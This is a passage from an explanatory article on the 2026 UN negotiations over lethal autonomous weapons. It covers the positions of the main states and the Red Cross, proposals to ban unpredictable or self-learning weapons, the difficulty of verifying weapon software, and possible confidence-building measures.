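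These removals don't make any unlawful weapon lawful. The existing law of war still applies, and the earlier drafts wouldn't have been legally binding either. But the next round of talks starts from a text that contains less about learning than the one diplomats had in December.

### Two more years, with the legal force undecided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text, and finished early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The expert group will instead spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according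 to its president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

An instrument could still become a binding protocol in 2028 or end up as another statement of good practice, and which of these happens matters more than the change of verb. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

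More than half of the convention's members support binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block them. By September, 76 states had said that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 members (55%), up from 66 in August by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

Support looks larger still at the UN General Assembly, where consensus isn't needed. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 states voted in 2025 for a resolution that, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly's 2025 resolution expressed concern that autonomous weapons could make it easier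 to start wars and could spread to armed groups, but accepted that new technologies might sometimes help to protect civilians. These votes don't oblige states to do anything, and they commit a state to much less than signing a treaty would.

### What the main parties want, and why

Russia says that existing law already covers these weapons fully. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for extra preventive restrictions, that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. He is right that the law applies, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for software or specify when a retrained network needs a new review. This leaves the hardest questions about learning to the army that owns the weapon. Russia also promised in September to work constructively on a new mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість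 про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a later Guardian report that Russia had dragged out the November talks to block tougher limits.

The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and pressed for flexibility on human judgment. Its delegate argued that the experts needed several more years, with subgroups for legal and technical detail. Treaty supporters could reasonably see this as a way to postpone a decision. But nobody has settled what counts as a modification of a system that learns, and a treaty that ignored the question would be easy to evade.

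India doesn't want rules that stigmatise new technology and points out that countries face different threats. Singapore makes the best practical case for waiting. It hopes for binding rules, but says a treaty without the states most able to build these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

Treaty supporters reply that waiting also carries risks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to act before the weapons become "entrenched in military practice". An army that has bought 100,000 drones will resist a rule that forbids them. Austria fears that national rules will multiply and undermine the law, and New Zealand argues that common obligations would help states comply with it.

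Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as states did with landmines. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that this would split the effort. The mine treaty gives some support to both sides, since most countries joined it but Russia never did.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It supports the ban because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people wouldn't risk attacking civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. The limit on other weapons would rule out targets that are military only temporarily, such as a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. A weapon sent to destroy the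 bus might arrive after it has gone back to carrying passengers.

### Two proposals that would reach learning machines

The third part of the Red Cross position is a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described in 2021 as weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The July 2026 draft contained a similar ban on using a weapon if its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Brazil said the final report fell short of recognising that ban.

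How much this would cover depends on what people have to predict. Nobody can predict how a neural network will respond to every possible image, so a strict reading would forbid nearly every image-recognition system based on machine learning. Under a looser reading, a commander would only have to foresee the effects of a particular attack. The same drone might then be allowed to fly for ten minutes over empty sea but not for an hour over a town. A weapon that learned after activation would have trouble meeting either standard, because its test results would describe how it behaved before that learning.

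On the looser reading, the ban would probably not cover Phalanx, whose crew knows roughly what will trigger it. Whether it would cover the Harpy is arguable, since the people who launch it may not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. If the story of Ukraine's "Terminator mode" is accurate, that test would be the most likely to fall within the ban, because nobody could have foreseen whom the drones would kill. The problem would be the order to attack everything, more than any learning by the drones.

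China proposed a much narrower category in a working paper to the Group in 2018, and later used similar terms for "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It gave five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

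If a weapon must have all five features, no weapon known to be in service qualifies. A landmine comes closest, with roughly four, but it doesn't learn. An army could keep a dangerous learning drone outside the category by fitting it with a stop button. China could therefore support a ban on these weapons and still build almost any weapon its engineers are likely to design.

The fifth characteristic would be more useful as a separate rule. It directly addresses learning after activation, and there is no good evidence that any army depends on that yet. States have banned a weapon before it came into general use, when they added a protocol on blinding lasers to this same convention in 1995. But a ban on learning would be harder to verify, because it forbids something software does rather than a device an inspector can examine.

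### Why inspectors can't simply check

Arms control works best with objects that are large and hard to move. The only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks without it may be a software setting, which an army could change the day after an inspection.

Digital fingerprints of the software would help inspectors only if the army could not swap the software before an inspection. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and 50 of them carry a forbidden version. Inspectors who checked the fingerprints of 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If an hour's warning let the army reload the approved version, the inspectors would find none.

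This weakens the threat of punishment as well. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the others catch it, and d the probability that they do. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

d > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, a 20% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If the chance of detection is only 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain, and few governments would impose one that severe on a powerful state.

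Engineers could store the weights in sealed memory that nobody can rewrite without leaving a mark. Inspectors would then check the seals, and the army would declare each update. But an army at war might need to change the weights overnight to correct a fault or respond to a new decoy. A fingerprint identifies a version without revealing its contents, which matters because Türkiye has insisted that the September text creates no duty to share source code or training data. The fingerprint can't show how that version behaves, though, so inspectors would have to test the drone themselves, and its owner would fear that they might learn how to defeat it.

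Hardware is easier to examine than software. Inspectors could confirm that a drone has a working radio receiver and a separate shut-off circuit, but they could not confirm that anyone would use them in battle.

### What states can do without proof

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce suspicion between states without proving compliance. At the September meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. The December draft had encouraged states to compare their legal reviews, within the limits of military and commercial secrecy. Such exchanges can spread good testing methods, but a state can choose to describe only its best programmes.

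Notification would be more useful in a crisis. A navy could announce where and when it will operate uncrewed ships, and whether they may fire without approval. In RAND's wargame, the American side couldn't tell the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions. A notice might have helped if the Americans had believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a comparable agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. It set rules for ships operating close together and provided for regular meetings about incidents, without weapons inspections.

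If states shared incident reports, allies could learn of a fault in a component that several of their armies had bought. A quick message to a rival that a strike was unintended might prevent retaliation, but a state that meant to attack could send the same message. A recording from the weapon would make the claim more believable, which is another reason to regret that the text no longer includes traceability. The December draft asked states only to investigate possible violations internally, so even that version would not have required them to tell one another anything.

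States have gone further in pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so explicitly in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. A 2025 draft resolution at the UN General Assembly addresses the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Nobody can verify these pledges, but leaders have a selfish reason to keep them, since few would want to hand a machine the decision to launch. The pledges don't cover the warning systems that leaders rely on, such as the one that showed Petrov a false alarm in 1983.
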